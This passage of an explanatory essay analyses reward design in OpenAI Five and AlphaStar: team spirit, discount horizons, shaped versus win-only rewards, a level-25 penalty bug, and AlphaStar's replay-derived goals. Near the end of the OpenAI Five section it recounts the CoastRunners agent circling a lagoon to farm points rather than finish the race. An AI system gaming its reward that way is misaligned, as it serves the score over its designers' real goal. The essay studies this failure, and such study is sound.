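The factor of 5 equals the number of heroes, which agrees with an older result. In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnell and Ng (2005) proved that, in the worst case, algorithms that learn only from a shared reward need a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of agents. That requirement would be impractical for thousands of agents, but it is manageable for five, though it still means many more examples. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same kind of noise for the family of algorithms that OpenAI Five used. Teammates' contributions to a shared reward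 add variance to each agent's updates and slow its learning.

The model leaves out the effect of a hero's actions on teammates, which is what makes team spirit useful. A hero who stuns an enemy so that a teammate can kill it may earn nothing at τ = 0, and more data won't fix that, because the reward doesn't count the help. Raising team spirit corrects the goal but makes the reward signal noisier, so it makes sense to raise it as the heroes master the basics. dfarhi gave this reason in 2018, saying that agents should first learn the connection between their own actions and rewards, and later stop pursuing their own reward greedily.

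### Four reported schedules

OpenAI reported four schedules. The last row is for Rerun, a second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch in 2019 with the final version of the game and the code.

| Source | Training run | τ at the start | τ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2018 | System as it stood on 6 June 2018 | 0 | 1 |
| dfarhi, July 2018 | The "current experiment" in mid-2018 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
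| Berner and colleagues | OpenAI Five, 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Berner and colleagues | Rerun, from 18 May 2019 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The figures do not necessarily conflict. The first schedule predates the final run, and the second may too, although the "0 to 1" in a blog post for general readers could also be rounded.

Only Rerun's schedule has exact timing. OpenAI began raising τ from 0.3 to 0.8 on day 13, when the agent had a TrueSkill rating of 210, and spread the change over a day or two. It planned a further rise to 1.0 but ended the run first, because Rerun had already passed OpenAI Five. (The paper gives two end dates, 12 June and 12 July 2019. The later one must be right, since the run took two months and OpenAI changed another setting on day 42.)

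OpenAI also tried drawing τ at random from four values for each training game and showing the agent which one applied, hoping the agent would explore both selfish and selfless play. Berner and colleagues soon decided that this wasn't helping and fixed the value. This left the 128 unused numbers that later worked better when set to zero.

### Tests of team spirit

To test team spirit, Berner and colleagues trained several agents that differed only in τ. The runs were small, with one eighth of Rerun's batch size (the amount of play that goes into each update). For each run, they compared the number of updates needed to reach a given TrueSkill rating with the number needed at the standard setting of 0.3.

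The run with τ = 0 was the fastest up to a rating of about 125, somewhat above that of the hand-written program that beats beginners. Runs with 0.3 and 0.5 then overtook it, and the run with 0.5 had the largest speed-up at ratings of 150 and 175. One would expect this pattern if noise matters most at first and cooperation matters more later.

The experiment does not reach the part of training where OpenAI used high team spirit. Its last threshold was a rating of 175, while Rerun raised τ at 210 and the version that beat the world champions was rated 254. Berner and colleagues present the idea that τ = 1 would be best late in training only as a hypothesis. They also lacked the resources to repeat every experiment, so small differences between neighbouring values mean little.

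Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five without its team spirit ever going above 0.8, which shows that full reward sharing was not necessary for that level of play. It doesn't show that 0.8 is better than 1, because Rerun also had the finished code and game version from its first day.

*Megaverse* (2021) tested team spirit outside OpenAI Five, using a fast simulator with eight tasks in three-dimensional worlds, such as searching a maze or collecting objects. It trained teams of two and four agents with PPO, with and without team spirit, and raised τ from 0 to 1 over the first billion steps. Team spirit made no difference or hurt performance in every task except one. In the maze search and in collecting objects, agents could score well while ignoring each other, and sharing rewards made it harder to learn which actions had led to rewards.

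The exception was a task in which agents stack boxes into a tower. A box placed at height h earns 2ʰ points, so each extra level doubles the reward, and the agents competed for the valuable placements. Four agents without team spirit consistently did worse than one agent alone, and adding team spirit improved teams of both sizes. Dota 2 involves similar competition, since when one hero takes a last hit or a kill, a teammate cannot. The comparison is only weak evidence about the best schedule for Dota 2, because *Megaverse* tested just one schedule, with three runs per setting, on much simpler tasks.

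More recent work suggests that team spirit doesn't always need to start low. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reviews results on cooperative StarCraft benchmarks, where agents that shared one network, as OpenAI Five's heroes did, and learned from the team reward alone using PPO matched methods designed to work out each agent's contribution. *s³* (2026) describes a way to train teams of language models entirely on a shared reward. Eight teams attempt each problem, and the algorithm scores each team by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the average of the eight, then gives that score to every member's output. Behaviour that successful and failed teams have in common cancels out, so the method doesn't need to estimate who contributed what. OpenAI Five had no parallel attempts at the same game to compare, and low team spirit was a simple way to get a clearer signal.

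### The Divine Rapier

While training Rerun, OpenAI ran into a problem that it tentatively traced to team spirit. The Divine Rapier is a powerful item that falls to the ground when its owner dies, and any hero from either team can then pick it up. As the agents in Rerun began to use it, both their reward and their TrueSkill rating fell. Berner and colleagues describe this as a negative feedback loop. When they repeated the training without the Rapier in the shop, the rating kept rising.

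The original OpenAI Five learned to play with the same item without such a collapse. Berner and colleagues suggest that the timing made the difference. OpenAI added the Rapier to the original run on 28 November 2018, after team spirit had reached 1, whereas the agents in Rerun encountered it from the start, at τ = 0.3. Because such a valuable item can change hands, a hero's reward in a game may vary more, and the agent may then fail to learn a reliable value function.

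The formula shows how team spirit could matter here. Suppose the hero with the Rapier earns 10 points in a few minutes and its four teammates earn none. At τ = 0.3, the holder receives 7.6 and each teammate 0.6. If a teammate picks up the item after the holder dies, the two heroes' rewards swap, so the value function has to predict which hero will hold it. At τ = 1, every hero receives 2 points whichever of them holds the item, and only a transfer to the enemy changes the prediction.

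OpenAI did not test this explanation, which would have required giving the Rapier to an equally weak agent at τ = 1. The original agent had also been training for five months by late November 2018, so it may have coped with the item simply because it was much stronger. Still, the same table and the same final game rules produced a failure in one run that had not occurred in another.

### Horizon and half-life

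Team spirit governs the division of points among heroes, and the discount factor γ governs their division over time. A value such as 0.9997 is hard to interpret, so Berner and colleagues convert it into a horizon, a span of game time:

H = T / (1 − γ).

T is the length of one step, 4/30 of a second, or about 0.133 seconds. If a hero earned one point per second forever, the discounted total would be H points. A reward H seconds ahead counts for about 37% of its full value.

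In its 2018 blog post, OpenAI described the same setting by its half-life, the delay after which a reward counts for half. For values of γ this close to 1, the half-life is about 0.69 times the horizon. The post reported that γ rose from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training:

- At γ = 0.998, the horizon is 0.133 / 0.002 ≈ 67 seconds and the half-life is 46 seconds.
- At γ = 0.9997, the horizon is 0.133 / 0.0003 ≈ 444 seconds and the half-life is 308 seconds, or about five minutes.

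Half-life and horizon are easy to confuse. A half-life of five minutes corresponds to a horizon of more than seven minutes, which is longer than a horizon of six minutes even though five is the smaller number.

Both values were long for the time. According to OpenAI, the longest half-life was 0.5 seconds in the paper that introduced PPO, 4.4 seconds in the paper on Rainbow, an agent for Atari games, and 46 seconds in a third paper. Many researchers, including OpenAI's own, had expected games as long as Dota 2 to need new kinds of algorithms, such as ones that plan at several levels of detail.

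In the final run, OpenAI raised the discount horizon from 60 seconds to 840 (14 minutes). Rerun started at 180 seconds and moved to 360 on day 20, when its rating was 232. OpenAI had planned to raise it to 840 as well, but Rerun overtook OpenAI Five while still at 360. Berner and colleagues concluded that the increase from 360 to 840 seconds was ultimately not important.

### What a distant win is worth

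A reward t seconds ahead has a weight of γ^(t/T), which is very close to e^(−t/H). A win 20 minutes (9,000 steps) away has a weight of e^(−1200/180), about 0.001, at a horizon of 180 seconds, and e^(−1200/840), about 0.24, at a horizon of 840 seconds.

| Horizon | Half-life | Weight of a reward 1 minute away | 5 minutes away | 20 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 42 s | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.000000002 |
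| 180 s | 125 s | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| 360 s | 250 s | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| 840 s | 582 s | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.24 |

A win gives each hero 10 points in total. Leaving out time weighting and with team spirit (τ) at 0, a win 20 minutes away is worth about 0.013 points now with a 180-second horizon, or 2 gold. With an 840-second horizon, it is worth 2.4 points, or 400 gold. If team spirit is then raised to 1, a hero keeps only a fifth of the points for its own gold, so the win at the 840-second horizon is worth as much as 2,000 gold.

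For most of a game, an agent with a short horizon is really learning to collect the rewards it can reach in the next few minutes, rather than to win. This works if those rewards lead towards winning. Gold now makes a tower easier to take a few minutes later, and the fallen tower opens the way to the next one. Each step falls within the horizon, even though destroying the ancient does not. When OpenAI trained a run on wins and losses alone, without these intermediate rewards, it used a horizon of one hour.

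Time weighting further shortens the horizon for the shaped rewards. A factor of 0.6 for every ten minutes acts like a second discount with a horizon of about 20 minutes. Combined with H = 840 seconds, this gives the shaped rewards an effective horizon of about 490 seconds, or eight minutes. Under the rule in the 2019 paper, time weighting doesn't apply to the reward for winning, which keeps the full 14-minute horizon.

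A longer horizon also makes the return noisier, which is a reason to start with a short one. If each step adds an independent random amount of reward, the variance of the return grows in proportion to the horizon H, so going from 60 to 840 seconds multiplies the variance by 14. An agent that cannot yet win a fight gains little from a noisy estimate of rewards 14 minutes away.

### How credit travels back through the value function

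Even with a long horizon, OpenAI's algorithm judged actions by the value function, V, without waiting for the end of the game. After each step from a state s to the next state s′, it compared the outcome with V's prediction:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Generalized advantage estimation calculates the credit for an action as the sum of the δ values that follow it, each multiplied by γλ once for every step of delay. OpenAI set λ to 0.95, so a δ counts at about 68% if it occurs one second after the action and about 2% if it occurs ten seconds after.

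Direct credit therefore reaches back only a few seconds, and the value function V has to account for rewards that arrive minutes later. Suppose a team kills three enemy heroes, which makes it likely to take two towers over the next five minutes. If V has learned this connection, it rises at the moment of the kills. This raises δ immediately, so the actions that led to the kills get credit for the towers before anyone has attacked them. If the towers then fall as expected, δ stays small because V already included their rewards.

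The term γV(s′) − V(s) has the same form as a potential-based shaping reward, with V as the potential. The value function thus adds a kind of shaping learned from experience to the shaping that people wrote into the table. But it is trained on the table's rewards, so its estimates depend on their weights.

V could learn about a distant win only through a chain of 34-second pieces of the game, about 35 of them for a point 20 minutes before the end. A related predictor shows that such a chain can work. Berner and colleagues trained an additional output of the network to predict the winner. Its target was the actual result in the last piece of a game and its own prediction at the end of the piece in every other. It learned to make reasonably accurate and well-calibrated forecasts, and an early version of Rerun could already identify, to some extent, situations that lead to a win.

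The value function can solve the problem of delay, but it estimates the discounted return. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win 20 minutes away would add only about a thousandth of its reward to even a perfect estimate. Making such a win matter more requires a longer horizon or a larger reward for winning.

### The experiment with longer horizons

To measure the effect of the horizon, OpenAI took an agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued training copies of it at several horizons, including 180 seconds for comparison. OpenAI started from a skilled agent because it did not expect a beginner to plan far ahead. Each copy then played against the original agent.

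Longer horizons gave higher win rates, up to the longest tested, between 6 and 12 minutes. The gains shrank near the top of the range, which fits Rerun's success at 360 seconds. Berner and colleagues conclude that their algorithm could assign credit accurately over long periods and learn actions whose rewards come 6 to 12 minutes later.

Lengthening the horizon also changes the goal, which may be a second reason for the improvement. A longer horizon gives a distant win more weight relative to nearer rewards. A win ten minutes away has a weight of about 0.04 with a horizon of 180 seconds and about 0.43 with a horizon of 720 seconds. An agent might win more often because it plans better or because its reward corresponds more closely to winning, and the experiment can't separate the two. Repeating it with rewards only for wins and losses would have helped, since a longer horizon could not then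 shift the balance between winning and other rewards.

In 2018, OpenAI's agents gave up gold to group together and attack towers, a common professional strategy, and OpenAI took this as a sign of long-range planning. But the reward table includes a direct reward for towers, and at high team spirit a tier-one tower outweighs well over a thousand gold for a single hero. An agent that looked only a few minutes ahead could have learned the same habit.

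Rerun overtook OpenAI Five even though a distant win counted for little in its training. At that point, its horizon was 360 seconds and its team spirit was 0.8. A win 20 minutes away was then worth 0.36 points to a hero before time weighting, about as much as the gold and experience from three melee creeps.

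## What the shaped reward did to play in Dota 2, 2017 to 2019

For most of a game, OpenAI's agents had more to gain from gold, kills and towers than from a win many minutes away. Three of OpenAI's experiments test the effect of the shaped reward fairly directly. In two of them, OpenAI trained agents on wins and losses alone, one for a one-against-one version of Dota 2 and one for the full five-hero game. In the third, it trained an agent without the penalty for leaving a lane. Most of the other evidence comes from people who watched the games and tried to explain what they saw.

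### A special reward for creep blocking

Before OpenAI Five, OpenAI built a bot for one-against-one matches. In August 2017, the bot beat several of the world's best players. It earned reward for winning and for basic measures such as health and last hits, according to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017).

At the start of a match, a good player walks in front of their own creeps and weaves from side to side to slow them down, which is called creep blocking. The two groups of creeps then meet closer to the player's own tower, where it is safer to collect last hits. Creep blocking happens before the opponent appears, so OpenAI trained a separate model for it, with a reward just for blocking.

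The creep-blocking model was also trained partly on human games. In *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), a Y Combinator interview, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman recalled that he first trained a network to copy the moves in expert replays. It reproduced the experts' movements but zigzagged even when there were no creeps nearby to block. Brockman improved it until it blocked reliably, and a colleague then refined it with reinforcement learning. OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that the one-against-one bot had learned entirely from self-play, without human replays. Because Brockman did the copying work himself, that statement probably describes the main network and not the creep-blocking model.

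The special reward for creep blocking turned out to be unnecessary. A team member left a two-against-two model training during a vacation and came back to find that it had learned to creep block without one. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reports that OpenAI had to teach the skill to the 2017 bot, while the newer bots learned it on their own.

The two-against-two model may not have learned creep blocking from wins alone. If it had the usual rewards for gold and last hits, a good block would have led to rewards soon after the creeps met. OpenAI published no matching run with the special reward, so nobody can say how much training time that reward saved.

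In another episode from August 2017, the bot learned to give up health, which its reward valued, for a larger gain later. This is how a shaped reward should work. Two days before the bot's public match, OpenAI found that the latest version lost a lot of health in the first wave of creeps. The team considered going back to an older version but noticed that the new one played excellently otherwise. It was baiting its opponents, which were other bots, into attacking too aggressively. OpenAI used the older bot for the first wave until further self-play had taught the new one to counter the bait.

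### One hero trained only to win

After the 2017 matches, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan assumed in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* (2017) that OpenAI had rewarded its bot for more than winning. He was correct, but OpenAI also trained a one-against-one agent on wins and losses alone, using 4,500 processor cores and 16 graphics processors.

The agent learned about ten times more slowly than usual. Its progress also partly stalled in the middle of training, whereas OpenAI's learning curves were normally smooth. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, which OpenAI equated with semi-professional play, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best one-against-one bot.

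These ratings can't be on the scale OpenAI later used for five-hero teams, because the bot rated 90 beat top professionals, while a program that can beat only beginners is rated about 105 on the later scale.

The 20-point gap may not be due to the reward alone, because the best bot came from months of engineering. OpenAI doesn't say whether the win-only agent trained for as long or used the separate creep-blocking model. The shaped bot first beat a semi-professional tester, barely, on 8 July 2017 and was beating leading professionals a month later. The win-only agent therefore reached roughly the level the shaped bot had about a month before its best matches.

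That is still a high level. OpenAI's tester had a matchmaking rating of 7,500, higher than 99.99% of players. OpenAI listed the experiment among its surprising findings.

However, a one-against-one match is an easier test of a sparse reward than the full game. The bot usually destroyed the enemy tower in under ten minutes, so the result came soon after the actions that caused it. The bot also had no teammates whose actions could make it harder to tell which of its own had affected the result.

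### Five heroes trained only to win

Berner and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with five heroes on each side. They removed all the rewards for gold, kills, towers and so on, and kept only the reward for the game's result. They used one eighth of Rerun's batch size, as in their other small experiments, and raised the horizon from 180 seconds to one hour.

The run reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. Berner and colleagues rated the hand-written program at 100 in one place and about 105 in another, so the agent was at least 50 points ahead and beat the program consistently. They had not expected the agent to play so well.

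Agents trained with the shaped reward learned much faster and reached a higher skill level. Small runs with OpenAI's standard settings passed a rating of 175 within 10,000 updates, while the plot of the win-only experiment extends to about 35,000 updates. A 20-point lead means the stronger agent wins roughly 98% of games. Runs with identical settings differ by only about 2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although OpenAI measured that variation only for shaped runs.

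The result of a game gives an agent little information. Each update covered about 3.9 million steps, which is what one team goes through in roughly 200 full games, so the win-only agent got about 200 informative rewards per update. An agent with the shaped reward could get that many from a few games.

The comparison doesn't isolate the reward, because the horizon changed too:

| | Horizon of 180 seconds | Horizon of one hour |
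|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward | Above 175 | Not reported |
| Wins and losses only | Not reported | 155 |

OpenAI had a good reason to change both the reward and the horizon. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win 45 minutes away has a weight of about 0.0000003, so an agent rewarded only for winning would have had almost nothing to learn from in the opening. With a one-hour horizon, the weight is about 0.45. But training with the shaped reward and a one-hour horizon might also have been slow, because the return would have included an hour of noisy rewards. Without a run that combined the two, it isn't clear how much of the slowdown came from the longer horizon.

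Reward sharing also changed. The standard runs used a team spirit of 0.3, while all five heroes share the result of a game equally. Low team spirit helps early in training, so the loss of individual rewards may explain part of the slowdown.

The small scale also makes it hard to predict what a larger run would have achieved. In OpenAI's other experiments, a larger batch helped more at higher ratings, and averaging over more games is especially useful when the reward is this noisy. A win-only run with Rerun's computing power might have narrowed the gap, or it might have stalled, as the one-against-one agent did for a while.

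The experiment shows that an agent can learn competent five-hero play from results alone, but not that it could reach a professional level, which is almost 100 points higher.

Berner and colleagues watched the agent's games and found that it seemed weak in the opening but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. Late actions are closest to the result, so an agent with a sparse reward should learn them first. If so, the shaped reward would have helped most in the opening, where a last hit or a death affects the reward immediately but the result only much later.

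### Five heroes on one lane

At one stage of the project, all five heroes on a team began moving down one lane together and fighting anyone they met. Berner and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, a strategy that small changes make worse even though a very different strategy would be better. Staying together brought more reward in the short term but hurt the team in the long term, because it left the gold and experience in the other two lanes uncollected.

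OpenAI responded with the lane penalty, which subtracted almost as much reward for a minute in the wrong lane as a win added. The system chose each hero's lanes at random at the start of a training game and lifted the penalty at a random time.

Most of the reward was for things that good players try to achieve, such as gold and towers. The lane penalty pushed the agents to follow randomly chosen lanes, which no good player does, and this forced them to try ways of playing that they would otherwise have ignored.

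Berner and colleagues later trained two small runs, one with lane assignments and one without. The runs reached similar ratings, and the researchers concluded that the assignments had helped little and may not have been necessary.

The test covered only early training, about 10,000 updates, and used a later version of the system than the one in which the problem arose. It also compared ratings, not the heroes' movements, so the heroes without the penalty may have spread out anyway, or they may have stayed together without losing rating. In the second case, the penalty could have changed the style of play a great deal without affecting measured strength.

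OpenAI solved a similar problem without changing the reward. Early in training, the agents were too weak to kill Roshan, the neutral monster that drops the Aegis, so they learned to avoid it and kept doing so after they had become strong enough to kill it. Agents that never got the Aegis couldn't learn from its 5-point reward. OpenAI therefore randomized Roshan's health in training games, between zero and the full amount, so that even a weak team could sometimes kill it.

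### Habits that observers noticed

Apart from the lane experiment, OpenAI did not test how particular rewards affected its agents' play. Berner and colleagues write that the agents' style is hard to analyse rigorously and "is likely influenced by our shaped reward function", but they don't say which habits came from which rewards. Some of the habits match the reward table well, and others do not.

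The early agents tended to choose large fights over collecting resources. According to Berner and colleagues, this led to quick wins when a fight went well and long losses when opponents avoided fighting. OpenAI reported that the agents beat a team of audience volunteers within 14 minutes at a public match in August 2018, and that an even game takes about 45 minutes.

OpenAI's list of major matches shows the same pattern. From June to August 2018, the agents won seven of the listed games in an average of 22 minutes and lost five in an average of 44 minutes. Every loss lasted longer than any of the wins. Part of the difference is because human teams surrendered in five of the seven games they lost, and because the agents lost mostly to stronger opponents.

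The time weighting in the reward could explain why the agents hurried, because it made a tower that fell after 10 minutes worth 1.67 times as much as one that fell after 20. The 2018 rule also reduced the 10 points for winning to 4.6 after 15 minutes and 1.0 after 45, which gave the agents a reason to finish early.

The agents later became more patient. They still relied on big fights, but they avoided fights and collected resources when they were behind. In October 2018 they won two games against Team Lithium, each lasting more than 48 minutes. The time weighting was still in place, so it can't have forced the agents to rush. One possible reason for the change is that the horizon grew from 1 to 14 minutes during the same training run. Another is that stronger self-play opponents learned to punish reckless attacks.

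The agents in the win-only run learned to coordinate team fights without any points for kills, which is further evidence that team fights did not depend on the shaped reward. However, these agents shared the result of every game, which encouraged teamwork in a similar way to OpenAI Five's team spirit setting. Irpan (2018) had noted that this setting was OpenAI Five's only direct encouragement for teamwork.

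The agents' treatment of support heroes also changed during training. Human teams usually give most of their gold to the heroes who benefit most from expensive items and leave little for support heroes. In June 2018, OpenAI's agents gave support heroes a lot of early gold and experience. The reward table may have contributed, because a unit of gold earned the same points whichever hero collected it. OpenAI said this approach helped the team reach its greatest strength sooner and press its lead. By the end of training, the agents were concentrating resources in their strongest heroes, as people do, even though the weights for gold had not changed.

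Last-hitting shows even more clearly that the reward table is not a reliable description of play. Both the one-against-one bot and OpenAI Five were rewarded for last hits. By OpenAI's extrapolation, the one-against-one bot got about 97 of a possible 101 last hits in ten minutes on an empty lane. A hand-written bot got 70. But the commentator Blitz judged the June 2018 version of OpenAI Five to be about average among Dota players at last-hitting. With five heroes, attacking towers and helping teammates take time away from last-hitting, and the agents often chose to do those instead.

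Two habits of the final agents seem to go against the reward. OpenAI Five was very precise in picking when an attack with a wounded hero was worth the risk, although the health function gives most weight to the last part of a hero's health, which might be expected to make a badly wounded hero retreat. It also used powerful abilities more readily than people do, although spending mana lowers the reward. Both penalties are small compared with the reward for a successful fight, so these habits don't contradict the table, but the agents' behavior can't be predicted from any single row.

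The agents also learned a strategy that had no reward of its own. They repeatedly gave up their own safest lane to take control of the opponents' safest lane. Professionals had adopted this strategy only in the preceding few years, and Blitz had learned it after eight years of play. The individual rewards for gold, kills and towers may have encouraged it.

To get better evidence about the agents' plans, Berner and colleagues added outputs to the network and trained them to predict whether each hero would soon help destroy a particular building. In the first game against the world champions, all five heroes were attacking a tier-two tower when a few defenders arrived. Most of the heroes left to chase the defenders, and the predicted probability that those heroes would help destroy the tower fell.

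These predictions can help distinguish a planned attack from an accidental one, but they can't show which reward produced the plan. The heroes could have attacked for the kill reward, or because they had learned that winning the fight was the surest way to take the tower. To find out, OpenAI would have had to train agents with different weights for kills and compare how often they chased opponents.

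### The penalty for reaching level 25

In two known cases, OpenAI's reward conflicted with the goal of winning. In the first, a 2018 bug penalized heroes for reaching level 25, although reaching it makes a hero stronger. OpenAI commented that a system can beat good human players and still have serious undetected bugs.

One could take this as evidence that rewards need not be very precise. The agent learned to beat amateur teams despite a large mistake in its reward, although a common worry about reinforcement learning is that training will magnify even a small mistake until the agent does something its designers never wanted. Other results support this reading. OpenAI's designers set most of the weights by judgement and hardly changed them, removing the lane penalty made little difference to the ratings, and even the agent with no shaped rewards beat the hand-written program.

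The bug is weaker evidence than it looks because few heroes reached level 25. The time weighting also shrank the penalty to 13% of its nominal size by 40 minutes into a game.

The easiest way to avoid the penalty was to win quickly, before reaching level 25, so the mistaken reward and the real goal favoured the same behaviour. A penalty for reaching level 2 would have been a much harder test, because an agent could have avoided it only by giving up experience from the start.

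OpenAI also fixed several bugs at once, including rare crashes during training, so its comparison of the old and new code can't show how much the level-25 penalty weakened the agent. The agent might have been stronger without the penalty, and beating amateurs is a low standard compared with what OpenAI Five achieved a year later.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. According to the copy of the post in the AI Incident Database, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and get a high score without finishing the race.

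The size of an error in the reward probably matters less than how often the agent encounters it and what the agent can gain by adapting to it. The CoastRunners agent could exploit the flaw in its reward repeatedly, and the best way to do so was to abandon the race. A Dota agent could lose points to the level-25 bug only once per game, when the game was nearly over.

If the agent did tolerate the mistake, that is partly bad news. The July 2018 issue of the *Alignment Newsletter* described the bug as "Not encouraging for safety." If an agent performs well despite a serious error, people won't notice the error from its performance, and it may cause trouble only later, in a situation the tests did not cover.

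### An improvement that training missed

In the second case, the reward had no known bug. A team member who was debugging a failed change to the network found by accident that the agent played better with 128 of its learned parameters set to zero. The altered agent won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one, but its shaped reward was about the same.

The numbers left over from the experiment with random team spirit no longer depended on anything in the game. They only added a constant to the input of the next layer, which already had an adjustable constant. The network could therefore have produced the same improved play without them, and training could in principle have found it.

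To check whether any change to the numbers would have helped, the team moved them in other, random directions. The agent got worse every time.

A rough calculation shows how training could miss the improvement by following the shaped reward. A win gives each hero 10 points and a loss takes away 10. At a win rate of 50%, these average out to zero. At 55%, the average is

0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 1 point per game,

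before discounting and time weighting. One point is worth as much as 167 gold, a very small amount over a whole game. The extra wins could easily disappear among the much larger swings in gold, experience and health.

The reward may have stayed the same because the altered agent earned slightly fewer points from other sources, which cancelled the extra point from winning. In that case, the shaped reward favoured something other than winning. Or the total reward may have risen by about a point, too small a rise to guide training or for OpenAI to notice. Berner and colleagues give no figures for the reward, so either is possible.

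A win-only reward would have removed any conflict of the first kind, but the improvement would still have been hard to find because it added only five wins per hundred games. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from an even one with reasonable confidence takes about 400 games, and the training algorithm was adjusting millions of other parameters at the same time.

The level-25 bug shows that an agent can become good with a flawed reward. But the 128 numbers show that a strong agent can still miss ways to win more often when its reward only approximates winning, even if the reward works as its designers intended. An imprecise reward may therefore do little harm at first and more as the agent approaches its limit, although a single accidental discovery can't establish a trend.

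Such harm is also hard to detect. On OpenAI's scale, a 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 1.2 TrueSkill points, less than the usual difference of 2 points between two runs with identical settings, so OpenAI's ordinary ablations would probably have missed it. The team could detect the effect here because they compared two copies of the same agent that differed only in those 128 numbers.

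## AlphaStar's rewards for following human strategies, 2018 to 2019

The version of AlphaStar that reached Grandmaster got its added rewards only from records of human games. It earned no points for gathering minerals, killing units or damaging buildings. An earlier version, the first to beat professionals, had looser extra goals that differed from agent to agent.

### Individual goals in the first version

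In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, each by five games to none. This version played only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map. DeepMind had trained it in a league, a growing population of agents that played against each other. The first agents learned to imitate human games. New agents then branched off from existing ones, while frozen copies of older agents stayed in the league as opponents.

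According to *AlphaStar*, DeepMind's January 2019 announcement of these results, each agent had its own learning objective. The objective set which rivals the agent should beat and could include extra incentives that biased how it played. For example, one agent might have to beat a single rival, while another might have to beat a range of rivals and build more of a particular unit. DeepMind's system adapted these objectives during training.

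The rewards were meant to keep the agents' strategies varied. StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no single strategy is best. If every agent pursued only the highest win rate, they might all settle on similar armies and never learn to face anything else. Rewarding an agent for using a neglected unit keeps that unit in play, so its rivals have to learn to counter it.

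Strategies in the league changed over its 14 days of training. Early agents favoured risky surprise attacks, such as building armed towers beside the enemy's base, and later ones turned to strategies like investing in extra workers. But DeepMind credited the league as a whole for this change, and its announcement includes neither the size of the unit bonuses nor a comparison with agents trained without them.

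A bonus for one kind of unit also specifies only a small part of a strategy. The agent still has to discover which buildings the unit needs, when to make it and what to build alongside it. Records of human games contain much of this information, and DeepMind took the extra goals for its next version from them.

### A reward for the result alone

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe the October 2019 version of AlphaStar, which played all three races. Its main reward, given at the end of the game, was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They did not discount this reward, so that it would reflect the true goal of winning.

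Without a discount, a win is worth the same after five minutes as after fifty. The value function also becomes easy to read. If draws are ignored and the agent has a probability p of winning, its expected return is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1,

so a value of 0.4 means a 70% chance of winning.

Leaving out the discount was more practical for AlphaStar than it would have been in Dota 2. A game of StarCraft II lasts about ten minutes, and AlphaStar received an observation every 370 milliseconds on average, so it made roughly 1,600 decisions per game, less than a tenth of OpenAI Five's number. Even with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9993, a reward 1,600 steps away would keep about a third of its value.

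The result was still a single number for 1,600 decisions, so Vinyals and colleagues made two additions to help the agent learn from it. The first gave the value function information from the opponent's side of the game during training. The value function could then distinguish winning positions from losing ones more accurately, which made the learning signal less noisy. The policy never received this information, and the agent did not need the value function after training.

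The second addition was the upgoing policy update, or UPGO. To credit an action, UPGO follows the game forward for as long as the later actions turn out at least as well as expected, and it stops before the first one that turns out worse. Suppose the value function rates four successive situations at 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The first two actions improved the agent's prospects and the third was a mistake, so the first action gets credit for a rise to 0.5 instead of 0.2.

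### Why the result was not enough

These methods can only assign credit for things the agent has tried. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it starts to build aircraft, it spends resources on units it cannot yet use, and it loses more games. Reinforcement learning then makes the agent less likely to build aircraft, although a skilled player might win more with them. To discover this, the agent would have to carry out a precise series of actions over thousands of steps before its results improved.

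*AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a master's thesis by one of the system's lead developers, gives a fuller example. The Banshee is a Terran aircraft that can turn invisible and raid an opponent who has weak defences against it. To use it well, a player has to scout the opponent's defences, put up the required buildings, produce the Banshee, research its cloaking device, and then attack, hide and retreat at the right moments. If any part is missing, the plan is worse than no plan, so an agent must discover all the parts together.

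If an agent carried out each of these five parts by chance in one game out of ten, independently of the others, it would complete the plan in one game out of 100,000. In many of the other games, it would spend resources on some of the parts and gain nothing from them.

Self-play also risked producing strategies that no human uses, and Choi notes that such strategies may work poorly against people. An agent that has never faced common human strategies may also be unable to counter them.

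Vinyals and colleagues therefore used human games in three ways. Every agent started as an imitator of human play, and a penalty discouraged it from drifting away from that starting point. The league's main agents also received rewards for following the strategy of a particular human game, which the designers summarised in a statistic called z.

### Extracting z from a replay

StarCraft II saves each game as a replay, a file that records the actions of both players. Blizzard, the company that makes the game, has released large numbers of them with the players' names removed. Vinyals and colleagues used 971,000 replays from players in roughly the top 22%. For each player in a replay, they extracted two kinds of information:

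- the build order, meaning the first 20 units and buildings that the player made, in sequence;
- the cumulative statistics, meaning which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present at any time in the game.

Upgrades are permanent improvements that a player spends resources to research. Effects are what certain abilities do to an area of the map, such as a storm that damages units inside it.

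By this definition, z describes the opening in some detail but only lists what appeared in the rest of the game. It does not record when or where the player attacked, how the player controlled units in a fight, or who won. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a smaller system from the Chinese company Tencent that followed AlphaStar's design and played only Zerg. Its z also includes the map position of each item in the build order, which matters for strategies such as building close to the enemy's base.

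### Turning a record into an instruction

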